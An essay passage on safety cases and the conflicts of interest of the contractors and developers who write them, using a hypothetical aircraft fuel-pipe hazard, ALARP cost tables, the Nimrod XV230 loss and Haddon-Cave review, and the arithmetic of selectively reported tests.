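# Safety cases written by contractors and developers, and their conflicts of interest

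## Safety cases and the people with a stake in them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Regulators and customers ask for one before they let a nuclear plant run or a military aircraft fly, and some developers of advanced AI now write them for their own models. The author is often the system's developer or a paid contractor, and either may benefit from concluding that the system is safe. Anyone who relies on the safety case therefore has to decide how far to trust that conclusion.

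Britain adopted safety cases out of dissatisfaction with detailed rules. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, recounts that until 1974 piecemeal regulations, mostly reactions to past accidents, governed safety in each industry. The Health and Safety at Work Act of that year set goals and let the organisations that create the risk decide how to meet them. After an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 and killed 167 people, Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to safety case regulations for the offshore industry. Cullen saw the safety case as a way for the operator to demonstrate "to itself" that its activities were safe. This reasoning is sound enough, since the people who run a plant know it best, but they also lose money when it stops.

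*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective (what "safe enough" means here), an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the steps of the argument, and the scope within which the argument holds. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Test reports alone are not a safety case, because they don't explain why the results show that the system is safe enough. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard for British defence contracts, also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

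### A fuel pipe above a hot duct

In a hypothetical twin-engined survey aircraft with ten people on board, a fuel pipe under the floor crosses a few centimetres above a duct that carries hot air from the engines to de-ice the wings. If the rubber seal in the pipe's coupling fails, fuel drips onto metal hot enough to ignite it.

An engineer spots the arrangement and opens an entry in the hazard log, the running record of each identified hazard, its assessed risk, its controls and its status. The ministry keeps an online safety manual called ASEMS, and the steps in ASEMS's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) would take the entry through roughly this course:

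1. Hazard: fuel leaks from the coupling above the duct.
2. Accident sequence: the seal hardens with age, fuel reaches the duct and ignites, and fire spreads in a bay that nobody can reach in flight.
3. Risk: the engineer rates the harm as catastrophic and estimates the likelihood from seal failures on similar aircraft.
4. Controls: a drained metal shroud around the coupling, and a new seal every four years.
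5. Owners of the controls: the manufacturer for the shroud, the maintenance organisation for the seal.
6. Closure: a reference to the evidence that both controls are in place.

Step 4 involves a choice that it doesn't state. The Ministry of Defence tells contractors to prefer eliminating a hazard, then substituting something less dangerous, then using engineering controls, and to rely on procedures, protective clothing or monitoring only after those. Here, elimination would mean moving the pipe, and substitution might mean electric de-icing. The manufacturer chose the third and fourth options, so the safety case has to explain why the manufacturer didn't choose the first two.

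This hazard is open, meaning its analysis or control is unfinished, until someone confirms that the shroud is on the aircraft and the four-year interval is in the maintenance manual. A plan to fit the shroud is not enough to close it. A closed hazard is marked as dealt with and stays in the log. Under ASEMS, nobody deletes an entry, even if the hazard turns out not to be credible; they close it and record why.

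The author can now build one branch of the argument. The top claim is that the aircraft is acceptably safe for survey flights in temperate climates. It rests on claims about each main hazard, including the claim that the risk of fire from the coupling is acceptable. That claim rests on two smaller ones, that the seal seldom leaks and that any leak drains overboard before it touches the duct. The evidence is a service record of seal failures and a rig test in which engineers pumped fuel into the shroud and timed the drain. If the aircraft moves to the desert, or the seal's life is extended to eight years, someone has to redo this branch.

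*Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry's ASEMS procedure for the case as a whole, ranks deductive arguments as the strongest, followed by arguments that extrapolate from evidence, and then those that depend on expert opinion or on custom and practice. The rig test belongs in the middle group. An argument such as "Pipes like this have flown for thirty years" belongs in the last group and takes by far the least work to write.

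The full safety case for an aircraft may include a database and shelves of analysis. Decision-makers mostly read a safety case report, which summarises the case as of one date. The case's author prepares the report for a milestone such as first trials, the start of production or entry into service, when decision-makers choose whether to go ahead. Under ASEMS, a safety case can validly conclude that a system is "not safe enough", and that conclusion costs little early in a project.

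Safety cases have spread widely, but it is less clear that they work. Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence that they do and that critics blame them for false assurance, though most practitioners think well of them. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for the Nimrod patrol aircraft that it lost over Afghanistan in 2006.

### How much safety is enough

British law requires risk to be reduced until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Ministry of Defence, following guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (the national workplace safety regulator), sorts risks into three bands. For broadly acceptable risks, following current codes and good practice can be enough. Intolerable risks must be reduced whatever the cost. For risks in between, good practice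 is only the starting point, and further measures are required until their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Some invented figures show how the test works on the fuel pipe. The fleet has 100,000 flying hours left. With no controls, the author expects one fire in that time and ten deaths. The shroud and the new seals cut the rate to one fire in ten million hours, which leaves 0.1 expected deaths. A leak detector would halve that again. Put £2 million on each death prevented, and take the measures in order:

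| Measure | Expected deaths prevented | Worth | Cost | Due under ALARP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shroud and new seals | 9.9 | £19.8 million | £3 million | Yes |
| Leak detector | 0.05 | £100,000 | £150,000 | Probably: it costs more than it gains, but not grossly more |
| Moving the pipe | 0.05 | £100,000 | £40 million | No: the cost is 400 times the gain |

Suppose that fires are fifty times more likely than the engineer who wrote the safety case thought, because the shroud drains badly when the aircraft banks. Moving the pipe would then prevent 2.5 deaths, a benefit worth £5 million, at a cost of £40 million. People could reasonably disagree about whether a cost eight times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, so the decision depends on one engineer's estimate of a rare event. If the manufacturer employs that engineer and would have to pay for moving the pipe, the reader of the safety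 case ought to know it.

### Who writes it and who answers for it

The designer placed the pipe above the duct and the manufacturer built it that way, though the two are often one company. The operator flies the aircraft. The buyer pays for it and sets the terms, and in defence the buyer is a ministry project team acting for the air force. Any of them may hire a consultant to write the safety case. An independent reviewer, who did not write the case and has no stake in its conclusion, examines it. A regulator enforces the law and may have the power to ground the aircraft. The ten people aboard and anyone living under the flight path carry the risk, and they may never see the safety case.

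The duty holder is the organisation or person that the law or the rules make responsible for the safety of an activity. In British defence, the duty holder is a person who is legally accountable for safe operation in their own area. The Ministry of Defence allows only "accountable persons", who answer for an activity and have the power to make safety decisions about it, to judge whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and tolerable. A contractor's statement that a risk is ALARP is therefore advice to the accountable person.

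The author and the owner of a safety case need separate names because the author writes it, while the owner answers for its truth and acts on it. In defence projects the contractor often develops and maintains the case, but under ASEMS the project member with formally delegated responsibility for safety keeps ultimate ownership, regardless of the contract. The signatures on a report also carry different responsibilities. To "agree" a report is to confirm that it fairly represents the situation, as far as the signatory knows. To "endorse" it is to vouch that it meets policy and good practice. Only the person who "authorises" it takes responsibility for it. Acceptance, the formal decision by a customer or regulator to rely on the case, doesn't relieve the project of its own safety responsibilities. All of this assumes that the owner can follow the engineering; people in the field call such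 an owner an intelligent customer.

Other industries divide the work differently. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue for the safety of their own part. The Military Aviation Authority believes this works because airlines fly in a stable and well-understood setting. For the most capable AI models, Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the case, a third party reviews it, and the board of directors or a regulator decides. If the board decides, the same company is the designer, manufacturer, author and owner.

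### What a conflict of interest is

The phrase "conflict of interest" is fairly recent. In *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, Davis and Johnston (2009) date the first court case to use it in roughly its present sense to 1949, and they found no ordinary English dictionary with an entry for it before 1971.

*Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993), an article for doctors by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, is the starting point for one influential account. A medical committee drew on his work for the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. For the survey aircraft, the primary interest is a correct finding on whether it is safe to fly,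 and the consultant's fee is a secondary interest. Wanting the fee becomes a problem only when it outweighs getting the finding right. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship, and the committee was careful not to call it more corrupting.

Michael Davis, in *Commentary on "Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board"*, describes a conflict of interest as a relationship in which someone is supposed to exercise judgement on behalf of another, but has some connection or interest that makes them less likely to judge correctly than they otherwise would. By this definition, a sales brochure for the aircraft involves no conflict, since nobody has asked the salesman to judge for them, but a hazard assessment does once a buyer relies on it. A safety case falls between the two, because its author argues for a conclusion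 and also reports a judgement that others will rely on.

Someone has a conflict of interest when they are trusted to make a judgement and have another interest that could sway it, whether or not it does. That much is common ground, and it is enough for safety cases. Philosophers still dispute the exact definition; Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, calls a clear one elusive and proposes a revision of Davis's.

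Suppose the hazard log rates leaks from the coupling as "remote" when mechanics find one every month. The engineer may have misplaced a decimal point, an honest error that could as easily have made the risk look too high. Or the engineer may be consistently too optimistic about this supplier's seals without noticing, which is bias and can come from money or habit. If the engineer has seen the mechanics' reports and writes "remote" anyway, it is fraud. The conflict of interest is separate from all three. It began when the pipe's designer took on the job of assessing the pipe, before anyone wrote the log, and it would exist even if the rating were right.

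According to the National Academies, finding that someone has a conflict of interest is a judgement about their situation, not their character. People in this position tend to protest that they would never let money affect their work, but it can influence them without their being aware of it. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether it has by looking at motives or at the work itself. A professional judgement is made up of many small decisions, a lot of them close calls, and readers who could spot a bad one may not get the chance until the harm is done. A hazard log with several hundred entries is this sort of work. Lawyers have long faced such conflicts, and as Davis and Johnston describe their rules, a lawyer is blamed for taking on a client without dealing with the conflict, not for running into it.

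### The stakes

An author can have several stakes at once, and they pull on different parts of the case.

| Stake | Who has it | Where it bears on the fuel pipe |
|---|---|---|
| The fee | A consultant on a fixed price | Each further day on the coupling comes out of the profit |
| The deadline | Any author whose payment depends on delivery | An open hazard in the last week holds up the invoice |
| Future contracts | A consultant or supplier who hopes for more work | Bad news may annoy the customer who awards the next job |
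| Liability for an earlier design | The company that drew the pipe above the duct | To call the layout dangerous is to admit a mistake, and perhaps to pay for it |
| Sales that depend on approval | A manufacturer or AI developer | No acceptance, no revenue |

Not every stake gives people a reason to favour approval. A manufacturer that expects lawsuits after a fire has reason to examine the coupling carefully, and a consultant on a daily rate gains from more analysis, whether or not it is needed.

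Buyers are not neutral either. The project team wants to know the truth about the aircraft, but it also wants to get the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority gives safety case duties to a programme's Senior Responsible Owner, who is by definition the one person accountable for the programme meeting its objectives and delivering its benefits. Buyers also face deadlines. Project teams sometimes have to pass a milestone with gaps in the safety information, and ASEMS warns them not to let pressure to meet the date rush their decision about what limits to put on the system's use.

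An operator loses money, or fails at its task, while its aircraft are grounded. A charter firm that wants its aircraft back before the summer season has an ordinary conflict of interest. A rescue squadron that must choose between its crew's safety and people in the sea has what the National Academies call a conflict of obligation, because it faces two duties and either could fairly come first. These stakes can also line up with those of the safety case's author. If the contractor's final payment and the project's in-service date fall in the same month, the buyer's review does little to offset the contractor's interest, because both want the coupling entry closed by the same day.

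## How the Nimrod safety case was ordered, written and accepted

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, took on fuel from a tanker over Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave (2013), the barrister who later led the official review, writes in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that within 90 seconds of finishing, the crew had a fire warning and a smoke warning almost simultaneously. They turned for Kandahar and sent a Mayday. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that they couldn't reach and that had no automatic extinguishers. About six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode. All 14 people on board died. An RAF Board of Inquiry concluded that fuel had most probably escaped during refuelling, or leaked from a coupling or pipe, and had ignited on a duct that carried hot air from the engines.

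In December 2007 the Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave to examine how the ministry and its contractors had looked after the Nimrod's airworthiness. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), covers more than thirty years of decisions. He thought the safety case had been the best chance to find the fault, but in the executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The Nimrod already had this safety case when XV230 caught fire, and it included the duct as hazard H73.

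### An old aircraft and a new requirement

Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. It carried hot air from one engine to another so the crew could shut engines down in flight and restart them. According to SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of the No. 7 tank bay. British Aerospace added a cooling pack to the system in about 1979 and fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment about ten years later. Haddon-Cave counted all three as design flaws that played a crucial part in the loss. Both companies were forerunners of BAE Systems.

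Work on the Nimrod safety case began before regulations of September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. The ministry's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the fleet, gave the first two phases to BAE Systems in 2001 and later did the third itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems had a conflict of interest because it had to assess a duct that its predecessors had installed. The executive summary contains no allegation that this swayed anyone. The usual reason for giving a manufacturer this job is that it tends to know its design better than anyone else.

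*Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, puts the cost of the first Nimrod safety case at £400,000. This fits with *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a 2017 speech to the nuclear industry in which Haddon-Cave said that the manufacturers took four years and charged "several hundred thousand pounds". Neither source breaks the figure down. Consultancy fees for a later version, Nimrod Safety Case 2, were more than £3 million, according to *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, published by Human Factors 101 and written by a former Health and Safety Executive employee who met Haddon-Cave during the review. Haddon-Cave complained that project teams paid large sums for military safety cases in general and got paperwork of little use, so the higher fees for the second case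 are weak evidence that the first was underfunded.

The Nimrod had been in service since 1969, and Haddon-Cave described the work on its safety case as "archaeological" because it relied on a search through old records. According to Human Factors 101, his criticism was that its writers used design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for ways in which it wasn't. He shared the concerns of John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, who thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the case that the designers should have written decades earlier. They recommended starting from the hazards, checking the controls on each and marking the places that needed work. They also wanted the case to claim that the risks are controlled, rather than that the system is safe. Under their approach, an unresolved fire hazard would have been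 among the main findings, instead of an unfinished item in an argument that the Nimrod was safe.

### Phases 1 and 2

BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004. In his summary, Haddon-Cave criticised the company for planning, managing and executing both phases poorly, rushing the work, cutting corners, and making errors of fact, analysis and risk categorisation throughout. It had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", meaning without a risk category. H73 was both, so the two groups overlap, and adding them to get 70% counts some hazards twice.

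"Open" was an accurate description of H73, since nobody had assessed it properly, and an open hazard is not a fault in itself. A contractor in this position can report honestly by beginning with the unresolved hazards, deadliest first, and explaining what it would take to deal with them. But for many of its open entries, BAE Systems only vaguely recommended "further work".

Haddon-Cave said in 2017 that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, took any part in drawing up the case, and that very few of them knew it existed. This was a serious gap for H73, because an estimate of how often fuel reaches a hot duct is only as good as the knowledge of leaks behind it. Nimrods had leaked fuel often enough in the 1970s and 1980s for people to stop being alarmed by it. The contractor shared responsibility for the gap with the project team, which Haddon-Cave criticised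 for failing to ensure that operators were adequately involved. The safety case also failed to deal with the lack of any fire suppression in the bay, where fuel pipes ran close to ducts at about 400 degrees.

### The handover meetings of 2004

BAE Systems presented its work to the project team and QinetiQ at a series of meetings in 2004. According to the executive summary, the company gave them the misleading impression that it had properly completed the task and that they could sign it off. It also "deliberately did not disclose" how much it had left open and unclassified. This finding of concealment is more serious than that of careless analysis. Haddon-Cave said in the 2017 speech that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. In the Review, he had recommended that the ministry discourage PowerPoint because he thought it led people to watch rather than think.

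By reading BAE Systems' reports, the project team could have discovered what the contractor had hidden, but it did not read them carefully or check the work in any other way. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task without adequate supervision, and it didn't follow its own safety management plan. Human Factors 101 quotes Haddon-Cave as saying it was unfortunate that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions", and as calling the ministry's monitoring the "antonym of intelligent". Someone could simply have asked how many hazards were still open and compared the answer with the reports.

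QinetiQ's job was to give the project team a second opinion. It sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting. It did not check that BAE Systems had categorised the risks properly, or that the reports contained evidence that the controls worked. It then signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave found that this was contrary to the relevant regulations and standards.

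QinetiQ's role was also unclear from the beginning. *Challenges for MoD ISAs* (David, 2012), a talk about the independent safety assessors who work on defence projects, notes that QinetiQ was never formally the auditor and in practice acted as an adviser. Haddon-Cave blamed the project team for failing to make a proper appointment, and QinetiQ for never asking what its role was. Unlike an adviser, who can wait for the customer's questions, an auditor is supposed to examine the work unprompted. Anyone who later saw QinetiQ's name on the sign-off would reasonably have assumed that it had examined the safety case.

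### The ministry's own phase

BAE Systems' concealment helps to explain why the customer signed in 2004, but it explains much less of the third phase, in which the project team "sentenced" the outstanding risks (put each one into a risk category). The team could hardly do this without knowing that the risks were outstanding. It rated H73 "Tolerable", but Haddon-Cave found that H73 was plainly not tolerable and that the team had sentenced the risks on an inadequate, flawed and unrealistic basis.

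The team's leader, George Baber, gave evidence about the rating at the coroner's inquest. Army Technology reported that he said the assessment had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have been correct and would have warranted further action. He called it a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe. An explosion in flight could only be rated catastrophic, so the category depended on the estimate of its likelihood.

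Accounts differ on when the team rated H73. According to a BBC report copied into *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, a thread on a pilots' forum, Baber dated the categorisation to a meeting in August 2004. Both news reports describe the hazard analysis as joint work with BAE Systems, but in Haddon-Cave's account BAE Systems handed H73 over unclassified and the team rated it afterwards. The order matters because in November 2004 a hot air duct belonging to the cooling pack ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. If the team had already rated H73, the rupture was a reason to reopen it; if not, the team called the risk tolerable after part of the same duct system had failed on one of its own aircraft. Haddon-Cave wrote that the rupture should have been a "wake up call", and Human Factors 101 reports that nobody considered what it implied for the safety case.

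### How much of it was outsourced

Haddon-Cave later simplified this account. In a 2017 speech he described the safety case as "entirely outsourced" to the original manufacturers, and in both 2013 and 2017 he dated the outsourcing to 2004–05. In the Review, he wrote that BAE Systems and the project team worked on the safety case between 2001 and 2005, and he attributed the third phase to the project team. The Review deserves more weight because he wrote it at the end of a two-year inquiry, and a conference speech has to leave things out.

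The speech's omission affects the choice of remedy, though. Haddon-Cave recommended bringing safety cases in-house, which is the natural response if contractors wrote the whole of a bad one. But ministry staff made the last error on H73 in-house. They were working from a contractor's unfinished analysis, and a team that had done the first two phases itself might have understood the hazard better, or might have made the same mistake three years sooner. Haddon-Cave's 2013 speech contains a diagnosis that fits the evidence better than "entirely outsourced" does, which is that people assumed they could relax once they had given the safety case to the manufacturer.

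### Replies and critics

BAE Systems responded to the Review by saying that "The cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This is partly fair, because enemy forces cut short the examination of the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. But accident investigators in Britain and the US Air Force's safety centre confirmed the Board of Inquiry's main conclusions. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct was the source of ignition. He was less sure where the fuel came from, and ranked an overflow during refuelling as most likely, a leaking coupling second, and a coupling damaged by a failed duct a distant third.

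The company's reply also does not answer the criticism of the safety case, because BAE Systems had left H73 open and unclassified, whatever destroyed XV230. The cause matters, however, to Haddon-Cave's larger claim that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. Baber's evidence gives that claim some support. He told the inquest that his team would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if it had known in 2004 what it knew later.

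QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report before replying in detail, and that it would seek to learn from everything in it. Neither company addressed the handover or the unread reports in its statement.

The coroner criticised the ministry more harshly than Haddon-Cave did, accusing it of a "cavalier approach to safety" and recommending that it ground the fleet until it had completed certain repairs. Haddon-Cave thought the remark was unjustified and the recommendation was based on a misunderstanding of ALARP, the legal test of when a risk is low enough. He attributed the ministry's problems to its structure, culture and procedures, not to indifference.

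Other critics say that Haddon-Cave dated the ministry's failures wrongly. He traced the decline in its safety culture to a defence review in 1998 and the cuts and reorganisations that followed. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a web page with no named author, traces the decline to an RAF supply policy of 1987 and accuses him of disregarding the audits and reports that documented it. A companion page, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, points out that he criticised one general for making savings of 20% but praised a chief engineer under whom the direct airworthiness budget had taken three consecutive cuts of 28% from 1991.

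These pages are partisan, and they offer too little proof for their charge that Haddon-Cave suppressed evidence. His own report gives some support to their narrower point that the trouble began before 1998. Chapter 13, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, quotes an RAF review team that in July 1998 reported low manning levels, declining experience and overstretch in the Nimrod force, and cited two years of earlier surveys with similar findings. In the notes of a meeting that September, the team's concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

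The argument over dates affects how harshly to judge the people who ordered the safety case. The critics say the regulations already required a continuous safety case for the Nimrod, that Baber should have inherited one, and that he did more than his predecessors by commissioning the work at all. Haddon-Cave dates the requirement to September 2002, which would mean the project team started before it had to. On either view, the team was trying to fill a gap of about thirty years with one contract, which may be why so much of the work was collecting old documents.

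### Money, and the belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway

Haddon-Cave attributed the failure mainly to a "general malaise" that had little to do with money. He wrote that it had fatally undermined the process. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so preparing the safety case seemed to them like paperwork. This assumption may also help explain the concealment at the handover, without excusing it, since someone who believes that the aircraft is safe may see an unfinished hazard entry as an unfinished form. This last point is an inference that Haddon-Cave doesn't make in his summary.

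Even if past flying was a fair guide to future flying, the assumption was a poor one, because a fleet can go a long time without a fire and still be at substantial risk of one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the true rate is one fire in every 100,000 hours. A fleet would still have about a one in twenty chance of flying 300,000 hours without a fire, and roughly a one in four chance of at least one in the next 30,000 hours. The Nimrod's past was also an unreliable guide to its future, because the aircraft were older, had been refuelling in the air with permanent equipment only since about 1989, and were being used heavily over Afghanistan and Iraq.

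The evidence of commercial pressure is most direct for QinetiQ. David, citing a paragraph of the Review, reports that relations between QinetiQ and the project team were tense, and that the company was anxious to stay on good terms and not lose business. This is a second-hand summary on a slide, but it describes the pressure that an independent adviser is supposed to resist. A company in that position has little to gain from telling its customer that the work isn't finished.

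The ministry was under pressure to save money. In chapter 13, Haddon-Cave describes Baber and a senior colleague, Michael Eagles, as so preoccupied with delivering cuts and reorganisation that they gave the safety case less attention than it needed. He thought this partly explained their failures but did not excuse them. Aerossurance otherwise recounts the Review's findings with approval, but says Haddon-Cave did not justify very well his view that "business" principles were among the causes.

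The executive summary gives no commercial motive for BAE Systems' conduct. Haddon-Cave found that the company rushed, cut corners and hid the result, and he raised doubts about its ethical culture. In 2017 he complained that military safety cases in general were often padded for "invoice justification" and tended to give the answer that the customer or designer wanted, but he did not say that this was why BAE Systems had concealed the open hazards. The summary also leaves out details needed to judge whether the company was influenced by a wish to finish the job and be paid, such as the ministry's payment terms and deadlines.

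All three organisations believed the Nimrod was safe, though they were under different financial pressures. The project team earned no fee from the safety case and still rated H73 as tolerable, so taking the profit out of the work would not have been enough to save XV230. But the belief also suited all three, because it meant BAE Systems could treat the job as finished, QinetiQ could avoid a quarrel with its customer, and the project team could pursue its savings targets and keep the aircraft flying.

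## How pay and deadlines change what a safety case says

BAE Systems concealed how many of the Nimrod's hazards were still open, but an author's stake in the conclusion can also distort a safety case in which every sentence is true. Writing a safety case involves hundreds of choices, and an author who wants to finish can make a defensible choice each time and still reach a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support.

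Suppose a consultant is writing the safety case for the survey aircraft whose fuel pipe crosses above a hot duct. The fee is fixed, and the last part is due when the consultant delivers the case on 31 March. The client is the manufacturer, which would have to pay to move the pipe.

### Where a stake can act without a false statement

The consultant first chooses the scope. The case could cover the aircraft as it flies today, with seals of all ages, or as designed, with every seal new. The design version is quicker because the drawings are on file and nobody has to visit the hangar. Haddon-Cave found that people who wrote safety cases for old military aircraft tended to work on this "as designed" basis and ignore deterioration. A report that states this scope contains nothing false, but it omits the hardened seal that would start the fire.

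The consultant then lists the hazards. A good way to find them is to hold a two-day meeting of designers, pilots and mechanics. The mechanics are busy until April, so the consultant holds the meeting without them, and nobody mentions that the coupling leaks a little fuel after a cold night. The list can also separate things that are dangerous only together. "Fuel leak in underfloor bay" and "hot duct in underfloor bay" may each look manageable as separate entries. A longer list doesn't help much. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and a reader who has read 240 entries, including one for the sharp edge of a locker door, may well assume that the author has thought of everything.

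Then the consultant has to estimate how often the coupling will leak. Suppose that under the customer's rules a leak is "remote" if it happens less than once in 100,000 flying hours, and similar aircraft have had six leaks in 300,000 hours. That is one leak every 50,000 hours, so the leak isn't remote. But two of the six involved an older type of seal, and in two others a mechanic had fitted the seal badly. If the consultant excludes those four, the rate falls to one every 150,000 hours, the leak counts as remote, and the hazard drops a class.

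An engineer could defend either exclusion, though mechanics will sometimes fit seals badly on this aircraft too. But if the older seals account for 100,000 of the hours, those hours should be excluded along with the leaks. That brings the rate back up to one in 100,000, and the leak is no longer remote. A consultant who already has the answer they hoped for has little reason to look for that correction. If the first calculation had come out as "remote", they would probably not have gone back to the records.

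The consultant tests the shroud around the coupling on a level rig because it is free in March, while a tilting rig isn't free until May. Fuel drains overboard in time in all ten runs, and the report gives the result accurately. But this shroud drains badly when the aircraft banks, and a survey aircraft spends much of its time turning.

The top claim might then read "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated". Tim Kelly, one of the York engineers whose concerns Haddon-Cave shared, used this wording to illustrate a trap he called "the approximation to the truth". As Haddon-Cave summarises it, a reader has to go to the hazard log to follow such a claim, and the argument there is less straightforward. Because the claim covers only "identified" hazards, it is also easier to support when the author has found fewer of them, and it could be true of the consultant's list even though the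 mechanics never saw that list.

Pay and deadlines can also affect where a safety case states the limits of its evidence. If a warning that the shroud has only passed a level test appears on the first page of the summary, the operator may forbid steep turns until May, which nobody paying for the work wants. The same warning would be just as true in an appendix, but it would probably have no effect there.

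### The apologetic safety case

Kelly's list of traps also includes the "apologetic safety case", which explains away a known flaw. Haddon-Cave summarises its typical form as "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". It lets developers avoid redesign, which is often economically or politically unacceptable once a system is in production. For the survey aircraft, the argument might be that the pipe crosses above the duct, but it's OK because a shroud catches any leak, mechanics change the seal every four years, and the crew would smell fuel.

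Reasons like these can be good ones, since ALARP may not require the manufacturer to spend £40 million on moving the pipe. An old aircraft with a known flaw and strong controls may be acceptably safe, and whoever writes its safety case has to be able to argue that. But it is a bad sign when the conclusion stays the same whichever reason is taken away. If a test shows that the shroud drains badly, and the author replies that the crew would smell fuel anyway and leaves the rating unchanged, the rating never depended on the shroud. It is also a bad sign if nobody has worked out what a redesign would cost.

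The pressure to excuse a design's flaws in its safety case grows with time. While the pipe exists only on a drawing, a designer can move it in an afternoon. Once the fleet has been built, moving it costs £40 million. An author who starts work after the design is finished therefore has a client with much more to lose from bad news, even if the author's fee is the same.

### One pass out of five

Selective testing is the easiest of these distortions to quantify. Suppose a reader thinks an aircraft is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A safe aircraft passes a certain test 90% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 30% of the time. The author names the test in advance, runs it once and reports a pass. Out of 100 safe aircraft and 100 unsafe ones, 90 safe and 30 unsafe aircraft would pass, so the reader should now be 75% confident (90/120) that this one is safe.

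Now suppose the author can try up to five times, stops at the first pass and reports only that. A safe aircraft will almost certainly pass. An unsafe one has a 0.7⁵, or about 17%, chance of failing all five tries, so it gets a pass about 83% of the time. The reader's confidence that the aircraft is safe should be 1/(1 + 0.83), or about 55%, which is hardly higher than before the test.

| Tries the author can make | Chance that an unsafe aircraft gets a pass | Confidence that a reported pass justifies |
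|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 75% |
| 2 | 51% | 66% |
| 3 | 66% | 60% |
| 5 | 83% | 55% |
| 10 | 97% | 51% |

The reported sentence, "the aircraft passed the test", is true in every row, but the unreported failures are far more informative than the pass. A reader who learned that one failure came before the pass should lower their confidence to 30%. If there were four failures before the pass, their confidence should fall to about one in 800.

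These figures assume the tries are independent, which might be roughly true if the author varied the specimen or the flight conditions. Repeated runs of the same test on the same rig tend to agree, so picking among them distorts the result less.

Honest authors also lose out. A reader who can't tell whether the author ran one planned test or picked a result from up to five, and thinks the two equally likely, should be about 63% confident on seeing a pass. The author who ran only the planned test has evidence that justifies 75% confidence, but can't get credit for it without showing that the plan came first. The author's motives don't change the calculation. An engineer who throws out four failures because she sincerely believes the rig was faulty may be right, but a reader who sees only the fifth result can't check.

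### When a sceptical reader can undo the selection

A reader who knows about the five tries can correct for them. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) analysed when such suspicion is enough. They considered a decision-maker who gets verifiable information from people with a stake in the decision, so the danger is what those people leave out. A single interested party may be a sufficient source if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and that party's preferences.

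In the fuel pipe example, the reader would know that a shroud can drain badly in a turn, and that the consultant would gladly have reported a good result at 30 degrees of bank. Since the report contains no such result, the reader would assume the worst and reject the safety case. A consultant who expects this has good reason to run the test at that angle and report the result if the shroud passes, because omitting it would no longer help.

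Each step can fail. A reader who doesn't know that bank angle matters won't notice the gap. A missing hazard is harder to detect than a missing test, because the report may contain nothing to show where it should have been. A deadline also weakens the inference by providing an innocent explanation for the gap, in this case that the tilting rig wasn't free until May. And a project team waiting for its aircraft may not be willing to refuse.

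Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition between interested parties is not generally enough if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for knowledge and scepticism. An insurer that would have to pay for a fire might well ask about steep turns. Two consultants competing for the manufacturer's business probably wouldn't, because they both want to please the same client. The ten people on board have the strongest interest in asking, but they don't have a test rig to check the answer.

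### Experiments on people given a side

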